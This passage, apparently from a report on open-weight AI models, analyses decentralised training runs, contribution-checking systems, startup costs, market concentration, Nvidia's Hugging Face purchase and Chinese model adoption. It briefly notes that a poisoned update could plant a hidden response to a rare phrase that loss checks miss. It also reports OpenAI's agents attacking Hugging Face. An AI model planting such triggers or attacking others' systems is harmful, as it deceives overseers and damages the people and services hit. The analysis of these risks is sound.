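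Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates every 30 steps, more often than in DiLoCo, but compressed them heavily. Out of every 4,096 weight changes, each participant sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This made an update for the whole model about 146 times smaller, reducing it from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Participants kept the changes they hadn't sent and added most of them to the next round's.

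Each round had 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication. Lidin and colleagues say that uploads stayed within 110 megabits a second, but uploading 2 gigabytes at that speed would take over two minutes. The limit may have applied to each of a participant's eight chips, in which case participants needed a much faster connection than most homes have.

It also needed expensive hardware. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with at most 20 in any round, and each had to have eight Nvidia B200 chips. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz says the eight chips rent for about $50 an hour and almost no one can join on those terms. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, is developing a rival method, but the price alone rules out most hobbyists. At that rate, the published batch sizes and round times suggest the run cost around $2 million in total.

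Participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own cryptocurrency. In April 2026 Covenant AI left Bittensor, and its founder, Sam Dare, claimed that the network's governance contradicted its promise that nobody would control it, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Covenant AI Announces Exit from Bittensor Project After Calling it Decentralization “Theatre”* (2026). Later that month, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described a plan to train a far larger model on the same network without the company.

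Prime Intellect's later models don't show that outsiders can build a large model without weights released by a company, though they are sometimes counted as decentralised successes too. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training favours the attempts that succeed. Scattered machines suit this because most of the work is generating attempts, which a machine can do with weights a few steps out of date. But INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, one of Alibaba's open-weight models. INTELLECT-3 was also a fine-tune, and Prime Intellect trained it centrally.

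### Splitting the model between participants

In all these internet runs, each participant had to hold the whole model. Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes at sixteen bits per weight, and training needs several times more memory than the weights alone. Eight B200s have roughly 1.5 terabytes of memory in total, so Covenant-72B's participants couldn't have trained a model of that size.

The alternative is pipeline parallelism, in which each participant holds only a few layers and passes activations to whoever holds the next layers. These transfers happen constantly, so the activations have to be small. Avraham and colleagues designed Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, so that its activations are a hundredth of the normal size. Machines holding the same layers also averaged 5% of their weights every 20 steps, in the background.

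The run lasted 40 days in May and June 2026 and processed 500 billion tokens. Contributors supplied 330 machines over that time, mostly with consumer graphics cards. For each unit of computing power, the system processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional cluster would, and its training loss stayed close to that of a centralized run.

Demand to join was higher than the system could handle. Pluralis let in about 60 contributors' machines at a time, and 404 of the 612 internet addresses that tried to join never got in. Pluralis also ran 44 machines itself, so contributors provided somewhat more than half of the machines at any moment. The run couldn't have continued without Pluralis, because it ran all the machines for the first and last layers.

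Training a model together also doesn't guarantee that the public can download it. Each contributor to Pluralis-8B held only a slice of the weights, and Avraham and colleagues present this as an advantage because the model's value stays with the people who trained it. In *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), Pluralis proposes a method meant to prevent participants from ever assembling a working copy. A network could use that method to charge for access, as closed developers do.

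Cruz's Orion-100B is larger than Covenant-72B, with 100 billion parameters split into 16 parts, but it trained for only two days on 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total. The run tested the system on 48 rented chips in American data centres, and Cruz doesn't claim that it produced a useful model.

### Checking contributions from strangers

Early volunteer projects relied on trust. *Unextractable Protocol Models* describes a 2021 run in which organisers kept a list of approved participants and assumed that their calculations were correct. An open run can't rely on trust in this way, because a participant may send random numbers to collect a reward, copy someone else's update or try to damage the model.

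Covenant-72B used a program called Gauntlet to test contributions. Gauntlet applied a participant's update to the shared model and measured whether the loss fell on a small sample of text. Each participant was assigned different data. If an update improved predictions on random text more than on the assigned text, the participant had probably copied the update or trained on other data, so it received a negative score. Testing everyone in every round would have been too slow, so Gauntlet tested a few participants at a time and kept a running ranking. It also scaled updates to a typical size to stop any one participant from dominating the average. In an average round, about 24 participants submitted updates, and 17 of those updates went into the model.

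Pluralis relied more on controlling who could join. Its server checked each machine's memory and connection, and checked that it was running an unmodified copy of the software. It then issued a signed credential that expired unless renewed. Other machines refused connections from anyone without one.

These checks resemble the automated tests that software maintainers run on a patch, but maintainers also read the patch. The checks can catch laziness and crude sabotage. However, an update that lowers the loss on ordinary text could still add an unwanted response to a rare phrase, and a small random sample would almost never include that phrase.

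### Pooling people or modules instead of chips

More than a thousand researchers worked on BLOOM (2022) through BigScience, a project that Hugging Face coordinated. They divided up the work of choosing data, designing the model and testing it, but trained it in one place, on a French public supercomputer, without using a company's weights. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters and learned from 366 billion tokens, which took about 3.9 × 10²³ operations. That is close to the total for Covenant-72B, which came four years later. BLOOM had little training text for its size, with about two tokens per parameter against Covenant-72B's 15.

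Marin, a project led by Percy Liang at Stanford University, also develops models in public. Liang (2026) reported in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team published a forecast of the final loss before training a 129-billion-parameter model, and that the actual loss was lower. The run took 10²³ floating-point operations, about a fifth of Covenant-72B's total. Forecasts like this let outsiders judge whether a team understands its training recipe well enough to justify a larger run.

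Ai2's FlexOlmo, from July 2025, pools separately trained modules, much as Raffel had suggested. Each data owner copies some blocks of the same public model and trains the copy, called an expert, on private data alongside the original blocks, which stay fixed. Because all the experts learn to work with the same fixed blocks, Ai2 can later join them in one network, where a router chooses which experts process each token. The owners never share their data, don't need to train at the same time, and can withdraw an expert later.

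Ai2 reported that the combined model scored 41% better on average than the public model alone, and about 10% better than models merged with earlier methods. These results are more encouraging than those from merging strangers' fine-tunes. But Ai2's researchers trained all the experts themselves, so they did not have to get independent organisations to cooperate. The method also requires someone to train the public model first.

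### How far behind are these efforts?

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active at a time, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is seven times the total for Covenant-72B, which was released fifteen months after V3. Kimi K3's model card doesn't give the amount of training text. If Moonshot AI used as much as DeepSeek, K3's 104 billion active parameters imply about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, or 19 times Covenant-72B's total. The true gap is probably wider, since developers have been training on more text and doing longer reinforcement learning.

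In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest closed models were trained with about a thousand times as much computing as models trained over the internet. It thinks developers can overcome limited bandwidth, because they haven't yet combined all the known ways to save it. It is less optimistic that they can find enough chips. Computing for internet training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest centralized runs. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

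To judge whether that growth can last, Epoch AI looked at what other networks had achieved. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. A hundred days at that rate would be about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the K3 estimate above. Bitcoin's network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI concluded from these cases that internet training networks could grow by 30 to 3,000 times, but probably wouldn't reach the frontier this decade.

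Even that may be too optimistic. Epoch AI put the network behind Covenant-72B at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 300 times less than the largest data centres. The batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues published imply only about 7 × 10¹⁶, which would make the gap more than 4,000-fold. Covenant-72B also used less than twice the computing of the Consilience checkpoint from 2025, well short of twentyfold growth, though two runs are too few to establish a trend. Bitcoin miners and Covenant-72B's participants earned money, whereas Folding@home's volunteers donated their computing to medical research. People may be less willing to do that for a language model that is already behind the free ones.

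Large companies can use the same methods. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats training across one company's distant data centres as a separate development from community training over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could spread a single 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. Its data centres would have dedicated fibre links and identical chips, and the company wouldn't have to check its own machines for falsified results.

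## Do open weights help startups compete with large firms?

Startups can take a finished open model and spend their money on the product around it, without improving the model or pooling computers. This cuts their costs, mostly because many companies compete to sell access to the same open model. But large firms can use the same weights, the best closed models are still some months ahead, and the companies that run open models depend heavily on Nvidia's chips.

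### What a startup gains

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). A startup that builds on open weights avoids that cost, but so do its competitors, including the large ones. When an essential input becomes free for everyone, more companies can enter the market, and competition forces them to pass much of the saving on to customers. The startup still needs something its rivals lack, such as better data or a better product.

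An open model can also help a startup that never switches to it. Suppose a startup pays $600,000 a year for a closed model, and an open one could do the work for $100,000. Switching would take $150,000 of engineering time, and slightly worse answers would lose $50,000 of sales, so the open model would cost $300,000 in the first year. To keep the startup as a customer, the closed supplier can't charge more than that. The startup could therefore halve its price just by threatening to leave, and the benefit wouldn't show up in figures on open-model usage.

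It is hard to tell how often this happens. Nagle and Yue think cheap open models probably hold down the price of closed ones, but they can't rule out other explanations. Prices within each model family hardly moved while they collected data, from May to September 2025.

A startup that holds the weights can also fine-tune the model however it likes, keep using the same version for years and process private data on its own servers. Some companies avoid open models because they think their data would become public. Nagle calls this a misconception in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Eastwood's article for MIT's business school. But a startup that runs the model through a hosting company still has to send its data to that company. Amodei also pointed out that closed suppliers increasingly offer fine-tuning.

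Suppliers of closed models also decide what customers can use the models for. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first asked leading closed models for help with its defence. Their guardrails blocked the requests, so it used GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to the analyst firm RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*.

### Rival hosts and the "red herring"

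Someone has to pay to run a large model whether it is open or closed. Amodei called openness a red herring partly because of the cost of running open models, but openness still affects who can sell a model to customers. Any company with enough chips can offer an open model, subject to the licence, while only the developer and its chosen partners can offer a closed one.

Nagle and Yue compared prices on the marketplace OpenRouter. In 2025, sixteen hosts offered DeepSeek's V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services sold Claude Sonnet 4 at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. That summer, open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, weighted by use, and closed models cost $1.86.

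They attribute most of this gap to competition, but their evidence for that is weaker than their evidence for the gap itself. Among open models, the correlation between the number of hosts and log price was −0.23, so the number of hosts accounts for only about 5% of the variation in log price. They also had no data on what each model costs to run, and closed models may cost more to run as well as carry a higher markup.

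The number of hosts also depends on the licence. Kimi K3's licence, for example, requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and most of its first hosts charged the same price as Moonshot. The price of an open-weight model with terms like these may stay closer to that of a closed model.

Amodei's remark makes more sense from Anthropic's position than from a startup's. A good rival model takes business from Anthropic whether or not its weights are public. A startup buying access has a reason to care whether they are, because if one host of an open model raises its price, the startup can buy the same model from another.

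### Renting chips or paying per token

A startup can also rent chips and run the model itself. This saves money only if the startup uses the chips enough.

To run Kimi K3, a demanding example, a startup would need at least two machines with eight Nvidia B200 chips each, because the model's weights don't quite fit in the memory of one. At the rent Cruz quotes, about $50 an hour for eight chips, two machines cost about $100 an hour, or $876,000 a year.

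K3's hosts charge $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Most use involves far more input than output. If nine in ten tokens are input, the average price per million is:

0.9 × $3 + 0.1 × $15 = $4.20

The machines break even when they process 100/4.20 = 23.8 million tokens an hour, which is about 6,600 a second, day and night. But a startup whose customers work office hours might use the machines for only 50 of the 168 hours in a week, a utilisation of 30%. To break even, the machines would then have to process tokens more than three times as fast during those hours.

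The break-even is easier to reach if the alternative is a closed model. RedMonk estimates that K3 costs roughly a third as much as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If that ratio holds per token, the same mix of tokens from Fable 5 would cost about $12.60 per million.

| Utilisation | Tokens per second needed to match a K3 host | Tokens per second needed to match Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6,600 | 2,200 |
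| 50% | 13,200 | 4,400 |
| 30% | 22,000 | 7,300 |
| 10% | 66,100 | 22,000 |

The comparison with the host matters more, since a startup can switch from Fable 5 to K3 without renting any chips. Renting two machines costs $16,800 a week, so a startup that pays its K3 host less than that can't save money by renting, however fast the machines are. A startup that pays its host more may save money, but it also needs engineers to keep the system running and spare machines for breakdowns and busy periods.

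Hosts have a further advantage because they serve many customers at once. To produce a token, the chips must read the relevant weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. If many conversations are under way, one reading can serve several of them. Sharing readings is harder with K3, because each token uses only 16 of its 896 experts. With 560 conversations at once, each expert would process an average of ten tokens (560 × 16/896 = 10). Unlike a busy host, most startups can't fill batches of this size.

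Small models don't necessarily change the result if the startup rents data-centre chips. One B200 costs about $6.25 an hour at the same rate. To match the average open-model price from 2025 of $0.23 per million tokens, it would have to process about 7,500 tokens a second continuously.

Self-hosting is much easier to justify when a company already owns suitable hardware. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of Hugging Face downloads, found that the median downloaded model in 2025 had only 406 million parameters. A model of that size takes up about 0.8 gigabytes at sixteen bits per weight, so it fits easily on a laptop. A startup can use such a model to sort emails or search documents at almost no extra cost.

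Amodei is right that running a large model is expensive, and most startups would lose money by doing it themselves. They can instead pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model and still get much of the price benefit of openness, though they give up some privacy and control.

### How far behind are open models?

A low price doesn't help a startup whose customers want the best model available. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It measured the lag on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, it found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

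That method is generous to open models. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores to allow for uncertainty, and treated an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When it required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier.

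The true gap is probably wider than the measured one, for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers focus more on the public tests. Closed developers also sometimes hold back their most capable models, which leaves those models out of the comparison.

Open models were catching up faster until 2025. Nagle and Yue found that the average time open models took to match the best closed model on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 weeks in early 2025. But the four-month lag Epoch AI found for 2026 is slightly longer than its three-month average for January 2023 to October 2025.

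Kimi K3 came out after that analysis ended. RedMonk reports that K3 was comparable to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released twelve weeks earlier, on one broad index. But K3 ranked only tenth on the Vals Index, which tests longer practical tasks.

RedMonk argues that many customers need only a good enough model, rather than the best one. It thinks closed models became far more useful for coding in November 2025, and that open models reached that level between April and the summer of 2026. A startup that summarises contracts may not care that a better model exists, but one that sells a coding agent probably does, because customers can compare its agent directly with OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

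### How much do customers use them?

Some of the best public data on this question comes from OpenRouter, where open models accounted for an average of 21% of tokens but only 4% of revenue between May and September 2025. Nagle and Yue found this usage surprisingly low given the models' prices, and estimated how much customers could have saved by switching to open models.

For each week, the simulation switched every customer of a closed model to an open model that was both cheaper and better on a benchmark, if one existed. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, scored 0.75 on GPQA and cost $0.18 per million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.67 and cost $2.00, yet people used it far more. Simulated spending on OpenRouter fell by a median of 71%, with a range of 57% to 80% depending on the benchmark and how the replacement was chosen.

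They then applied the median to the whole market for paid access to language models, which they estimated at $35.1 billion for 2025. That gives a saving of $24.8 billion a year. This figure is very rough because OpenRouter handled only about 1% of that market.

The estimate also assumes that price and benchmark scores capture everything customers care about. It leaves out the cost of switching, which Nagle concedes may be significant. It also assumes that the open model would use the same number of tokens, whereas some models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and a low price per token can then produce a high price per task. And customers could make part of the saving by moving to a newer closed model, so not all of it comes from openness. (Nagle is also chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which signed the July 2026 letter in support of open weights.)

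In a less-noticed reverse calculation, Nagle and Yue asked what would happen if open models disappeared and their users bought the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Spending would rise by only 1% to 3.5% of the market, or $350 million to $1.23 billion a year, because few people were using open models and closed developers also sold some very cheap small models. This estimate supports Amodei's view more than the headline figure does. However, it assumes that closed prices would stay the same without open competition, so it leaves out any savings that closed-model customers get from being able to switch to open models.

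Use of open models has since grown sharply. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, the investor Tunguz (2026) reported in June that open-weight models had 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens in the latest week, among models the data identified by name. If open models still cost about a sixth as much as closed ones, their share of revenue would be roughly 26%. One week is a short period, and Tunguz notes that use jumps when developers test a newly released model. OpenRouter also attracts people who want to switch between models, so its figures probably overstate open models' share of the wider market. Tunguz himself describes open models as a fraction of overall use.

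Gradient Flow's *80% of AI Startups Are Built on Chinese Models* reports an often-cited estimate by partners at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, that nearly 80% of new AI startups are building on Chinese open-source technology. The title omits the word "new", and the article doesn't name the partners or cite a survey.

If the partners meant 80% of startups that already use open models, and a quarter of all startups do, then 20% of all startups would be building on Chinese open models. Investors also mostly see companies that are looking for money, and "building on" a model could mean using it for one minor feature. OpenRouter's 2025 data can't show the share of startups using these models, because they count tokens instead of companies. But if four in five startups had relied mainly on Chinese open models, it would be odd for all open models together to have only 21% of the tokens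 on a platform popular with developers.

LM Studio, a desktop program that lets people run models on their own computers, depends on other companies' weights. Its community page on Hugging Face offers repackaged models from other developers, often in quantised form. Longpre and colleagues found that this page accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own page.

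LM Studio's program runs AI models on users' own computers, which it couldn't do with closed models, and the company didn't have to train a large model to attract users. But anyone else can repackage the same weights, so LM Studio has to compete on the program itself. A startup can distinguish itself more from competitors by retraining a model, as Prime Intellect did when it made INTELLECT-2 from one of Alibaba's models, but this requires more money and expertise.

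### Why companies give weights away

Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." RedMonk, which reported the remark, calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model". Most companies that release open weights hope to make money from something else.

Companies that give away a model often make money from a product that people use with it. Suppose a customer will pay $10 for a job that needs both a model and computing power. If a developer charges $5 for the model, the customer will pay at most $5 for computing. If the model is free, the computing supplier can charge up to $10. Free models therefore benefit companies that sell chips or cloud services.

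Nvidia is the clearest case. It sells chips, so its Nemotron models can pay for themselves by increasing demand for hardware, even if they aren't the best models on the market.

Alibaba develops its Qwen models partly to attract customers to its cloud business. RedMonk notes that the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max has a standard Apache licence, while the 2.4-trillion-parameter version has a licence that restricts commercial use. Customers are unlikely to run the larger version on their own machines, so the restriction probably protects Alibaba's hosting business from other cloud providers.

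Meta makes its money from advertising and can afford to subsidise models. When it released Llama, it earned little from selling access to models, so giving Llama away lost it few sales and probably made it harder for OpenAI and others to charge high prices. But in April 2026 Meta kept its next major model, Muse Spark, closed. In August it announced a smaller version, Muse Glimmer, and promised to release the weights later.

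Mistral has no chip or advertising business to support it. Nagle and Yue list it among the companies that offer both open and closed models. For a company like this, open models probably serve as advertising and appeal to customers who insist on running a model themselves, while closed models bring in money more directly.

Startups benefit from open weights as long as releasing them suits the developer's business, and that can change quickly. A developer can't easily take back weights it has released under an MIT or Apache licence, but it can stop releasing new ones. A startup that relies on them then has to find another developer or keep using a model that falls further behind every few months.

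### Who supplies the open models?

A startup can cope with this more easily if it has many developers to choose from. Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI, which adds up the squares of the market shares. If four developers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of downloads, the HHI is:

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

Four equal developers would give 0.25, and a monopoly gives 1. (Antitrust agencies usually multiply the result by 10,000.)

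The Gini coefficient measures inequality among all developers in the market. It is the average difference between every pair of shares, counting each developer paired with itself as zero, divided by twice the average share. For the same four developers it is 0.125/(2 × 0.25) = 0.25, and with four equal shares it would be 0.

The two measures can differ widely. If 96 hobbyists join these four developers and nobody downloads their models, the HHI stays at 0.30 because customers' real choices haven't changed, but the Gini coefficient jumps from 0.25 to 0.97. On a site with hundreds of thousands of little-used models, the HHI is a better measure of market power.

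Longpre and colleagues calculated both from Hugging Face's internal records, which cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day. For most of the analysis they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody really uses.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. Downloads became less concentrated after the release of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that thousands of people adapted to produce particular styles. The share held by developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to more than half. Downloads began to concentrate again in 2025, as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen took 14% of downloads of recent models.

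Concentration was still low by the end of the study. The ten most popular publishers' shares for the final year imply an HHI of roughly 0.05, about the same as a market split equally among twenty developers. This figure counts LM Studio's page as a separate developer. Crediting each derivative model to the developer of its base model would probably give a higher HHI.

Downloads are also a rough guide to use, because a host may download a model once and serve it to a million customers, and hobbyists may download models they never use. The nine authors say the data are better for broad trends than for exact measurements of concentration. Four of them work at Hugging Face, which gave the team access to detailed records but also means the company helped to study its own platform.

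The study also leaves out closed models, so it can't show whether startups are gaining on large firms. Revenue is better evidence. In one week of September 2025, customers on OpenRouter spent $2.70 million on Anthropic's models and $831,000 on Google's, according to Nagle and Yue. They spent $76,000 on models from DeepSeek, the leading open developer. That week's figures imply an HHI of about 0.44 among model developers, close to the 0.5 that two equal firms would produce. OpenRouter's users may favour Anthropic more than other customers do, and open models have gained since then. Still, downloads of open models can be spread across many developers while most of the money goes to a few developers of closed models.

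### Chips, hosting and distribution

Competition between hosts pushes the price of an open model towards the cost of running it. But much of that cost is chips, and Nvidia has the largest share of that market. If Nvidia charges a high margin, hosts have to pass it on, so startups pay it whichever host they choose.

Nvidia has also been expanding into other parts of this market. In 2025 it licensed technology from Groq and hired its top executives. Nagle and Yue name Groq among the specialist hosts that keep open models cheap. In August 2026 Nvidia announced a $6 billion deal with Poolside, a coding startup, to support open AI in the United States. Nvidia is also discussing a takeover of Reflection AI, which makes open models, or a larger investment in it, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

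Nvidia's biggest move into distribution is its agreement, announced in September 2026, to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. If the deal closes, the leading supplier of AI chips will own the main site where developers find open models, including models from companies that would like to use other chips. Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting a range of chip, cloud and AI providers.

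Nvidia has good reason to keep the site busy, because more people running models means more demand for chips. But it could favour its own models in search results, or make sure new models run best on its hardware. It could also see which rival models were becoming popular before anyone else.

If Nvidia ran Hugging Face badly, users could move, since anyone may copy a permissively licensed model to another site. But a lot of software downloads models from Hugging Face automatically, so developers would have to change many programs and agree on where to go instead. Longpre and colleagues mention vLLM, a popular program for running models, whose automated tests keep downloading a small model that hardly anyone uses.

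The US Justice Department is asking about some of these risks, according to an October 2026 Reuters story, carried by NDTV, that relied on two unnamed people. Officials wanted to know whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", how Nvidia might use the platform to harm rivals, and who Hugging Face's competitors are. Such inquiries don't always lead to a lawsuit.

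The questions run alongside a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. Officials have looked at whether Nvidia offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. If it did, the hosts that startups rely on may have had less freedom to choose hardware. Nvidia declined to comment.

The purchase became less certain on 12 November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. He had campaigned for open weights and promoted the July letter. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, promised to keep supporting open AI, but the company gave no details of its talks with Nvidia's interim chief, Colette Kress, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026).

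The same day, Semafor reported that the Justice Department was conducting an antitrust investigation into Nvidia. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens* pointed out that Semafor didn't specify what the investigation was about. It may be the one Reuters had already described. The companies still expected to complete the sale in the first half of 2027.

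## How do open weights change competition between countries?

Most of the open-weight models that people now download come from China. They give countries without a leading AI company a cheap way to get a capable model that works in their own languages. Some officials in Washington see them as a sign that a rival is gaining ground. But the supply depends on developers continuing to publish new weights, and in autumn 2026 the Chinese and American governments both took steps that could slow publication.

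### Whose models people download

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models released since ChatGPT. They assigned each one to China, the United States or Europe based on where its developer is headquartered, and counted downloads from Hugging Face since November 2023.

| | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total downloads by March 2025 | 97 million | 177 million | 65 million |
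| Total downloads by March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million | 163 million |
| Share of the 2026 total | 56% | 36% | 8% |
| Share of new derivatives, February 2026 | 70% | about 26% | 4% |

Europe led at first, entirely because of two Mistral models. Meta's Llama 3 then put the United States ahead, and China overtook it in late July 2025. (Lambert and Brand also mention a total of over 3 billion downloads, but their regional figures add up to 2.04 billion.)

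Most of the Chinese lead comes from one company, Alibaba. Its Qwen models had 942 million downloads by March 2026, about 82% of the Chinese total. In February, 69% of new derivatives were based on Qwen models and about 1% on models from all other Chinese developers combined.

Hosted use also shifted toward Chinese models. On OpenRouter, their share of the tokens processed by open models rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. If open models still handled a fifth of all tokens on the site in January 2026, as they did in mid-2025, Chinese open models would have handled about 15% of all tokens.

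Lambert and Brand link the change to quality. On Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best Chinese open model passed the best American one in December 2024. The gap in quality has been much smaller than the gap in adoption. They think this is because people who want an open model usually pick the best one, so a small lead in quality can bring a large lead in use.

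If so, the lead could disappear just as quickly. Llama had 37.4% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025 and none by August. The zero exaggerates the fall, because OpenRouter supplied data on only the ten most used open models each month, but Llama had clearly lost most of its users there. Xiaomi, by contrast, released a model in December 2025 that had 27.2% of the tokens a month later.

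The report grew out of the ATOM Project, which Lambert uses to argue for more investment in American open models. He therefore has a reason to stress China's lead, though the report's counts come from Hugging Face and OpenRouter.

### What the counts miss

The table groups downloads by the model's country of origin, not by where people use it. If a student in Shanghai and a ministry in Nairobi each download a Chinese model, both downloads count toward China's total. The table also leaves out downloads from other sites, such as ModelScope, which many Chinese developers use.

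As in Longpre and colleagues' study, downloads are a rough guide to use because hosting and automated tests distort the counts. The tests inflate the counts of small models most, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads. By late May 2026, Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a two-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, had 206.8 million downloads, more than all of Europe's models combined had in March. DeepSeek's R1, which alarmed American officials far more, had 24.8 million.

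Lambert and Brand propose a measure that compares a model only with others of similar size and age:

relative adoption = the model's downloads after t days / the tenth-highest download count in its size class after t days

Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had been downloaded 166,000 times one week after its release. The tenth-highest count for its size class at that age was about 24,000, so its score, the ratio of the two, was roughly 7.

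American models do much better on this measure. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored about 20 after 180 days, and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B scored 11 after 60 days, while DeepSeek's V3.2 never reached 1. Some large Chinese models also did well, such as Z.ai's GLM-5, which scored 20 after 30 days. A score of 20 is easier to reach in the larger size classes, where a few models are popular and many are hardly downloaded. Still, the Chinese lead in total downloads comes mainly from small models, so it doesn't imply an equally large lead in demanding work.

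### Which models scientists use

Scientific papers show more clearly who is choosing Chinese models, because they list their authors' institutions. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles for the names of language models. He then trained classifiers to separate models that researchers had used from those they had only mentioned, and to remove papers that used a model only to polish the text. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

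Dunivin focuses mainly on the 40% of papers that used a single family of models. Researchers who compare many models routinely include both open and closed ones, but those who use only one family have to choose between them. In 2023, 80.9% of single-family papers used OpenAI's GPT models. By 2026 this had fallen to 44.2%, while 44.0% used an open-weight family. Qwen accounted for 22.0%, Llama for 8.6%, down from 12.0% the year before, and Mistral for 0.8%.

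Dunivin found that, after adjusting for publication date and field, researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight model compared with researchers elsewhere. At that ratio, if 30% of papers from elsewhere used one, about 49% of papers from China would. He attributes 44% of the growth in open-weight use since 2023 to Chinese institutions, which produced about a quarter of the papers in 2026.

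The split between Chinese and other open models is more revealing. These are his adjusted estimates for 2026:

| Papers | Used a Chinese open-weight model | Used another open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| With a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% |
| With no observed link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% |

Outside China, scientists who chose an open-weight model were twice as likely to pick a non-Chinese model as a Chinese one. This suggests that Chinese users account for a good part of the Chinese lead in downloads.

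Other explanations are possible. A paper published in early 2026 may describe experiments from a year before, when Llama was more popular. Scientists also aren't typical users, since they often need results they can compare with earlier work. And the classifier used to identify whether authors had actually used a model was right about 89% of the time, which is good enough for broad trends but could blur small differences. Even so, Dunivin's data don't support the claim that the world has switched to Chinese models.

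### Building a national model on foreign weights

A country that wants a model for its own languages can train one from scratch or adapt someone else's. Adapting is vastly cheaper. Suppose a public laboratory takes a model with 32 billion parameters and trains it on another 100 billion tokens of local text. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, this takes

6 × 32 billion × 100 billion = 1.9 × 10²² operations

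Adapting the model would take one B200 chip, running at 40% of its peak speed, about 5,900 hours. At $6.25 an hour, renting the chip would cost about $37,000. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. Training the same 32-billion-parameter model from scratch on that much text would take 360 times as much computing and cost about $13 million, plus the cost of failed runs. For the adapted model, collecting and cleaning the local text probably costs more than the chips.

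AI Singapore, a national research programme, trained the first versions of its Sea-Lion models from scratch, with up to 7 billion parameters. It built them to handle Southeast Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, which the leading developers had neglected. Later versions started from Meta's Llama, then Google's Gemma and, in late 2025, Alibaba's Qwen as well.

This history shows that a country can change suppliers. AI Singapore could reuse its texts and its tests of regional languages each time, since these don't depend on a particular model. It only had to repeat the training.

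Japan publicly supports both training models from scratch and building on foreign ones. The National Institute of Informatics leads LLM-jp, a public project that trains models from scratch. A group at the Institute of Science Tokyo and the research institute AIST makes the Swallow models by further training foreign models on Japanese text. The government also subsidises computing for companies. Outsiders traced one publicly supported company model, from Rakuten, to a Chinese base model.

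LLM-jp gives Japan people who know how to train a model from scratch, and Japan would need them if foreign developers stopped releasing weights. The Swallow models give Japan better performance for the money. The two projects complement each other, but a government with a small budget may have to choose between the two approaches.

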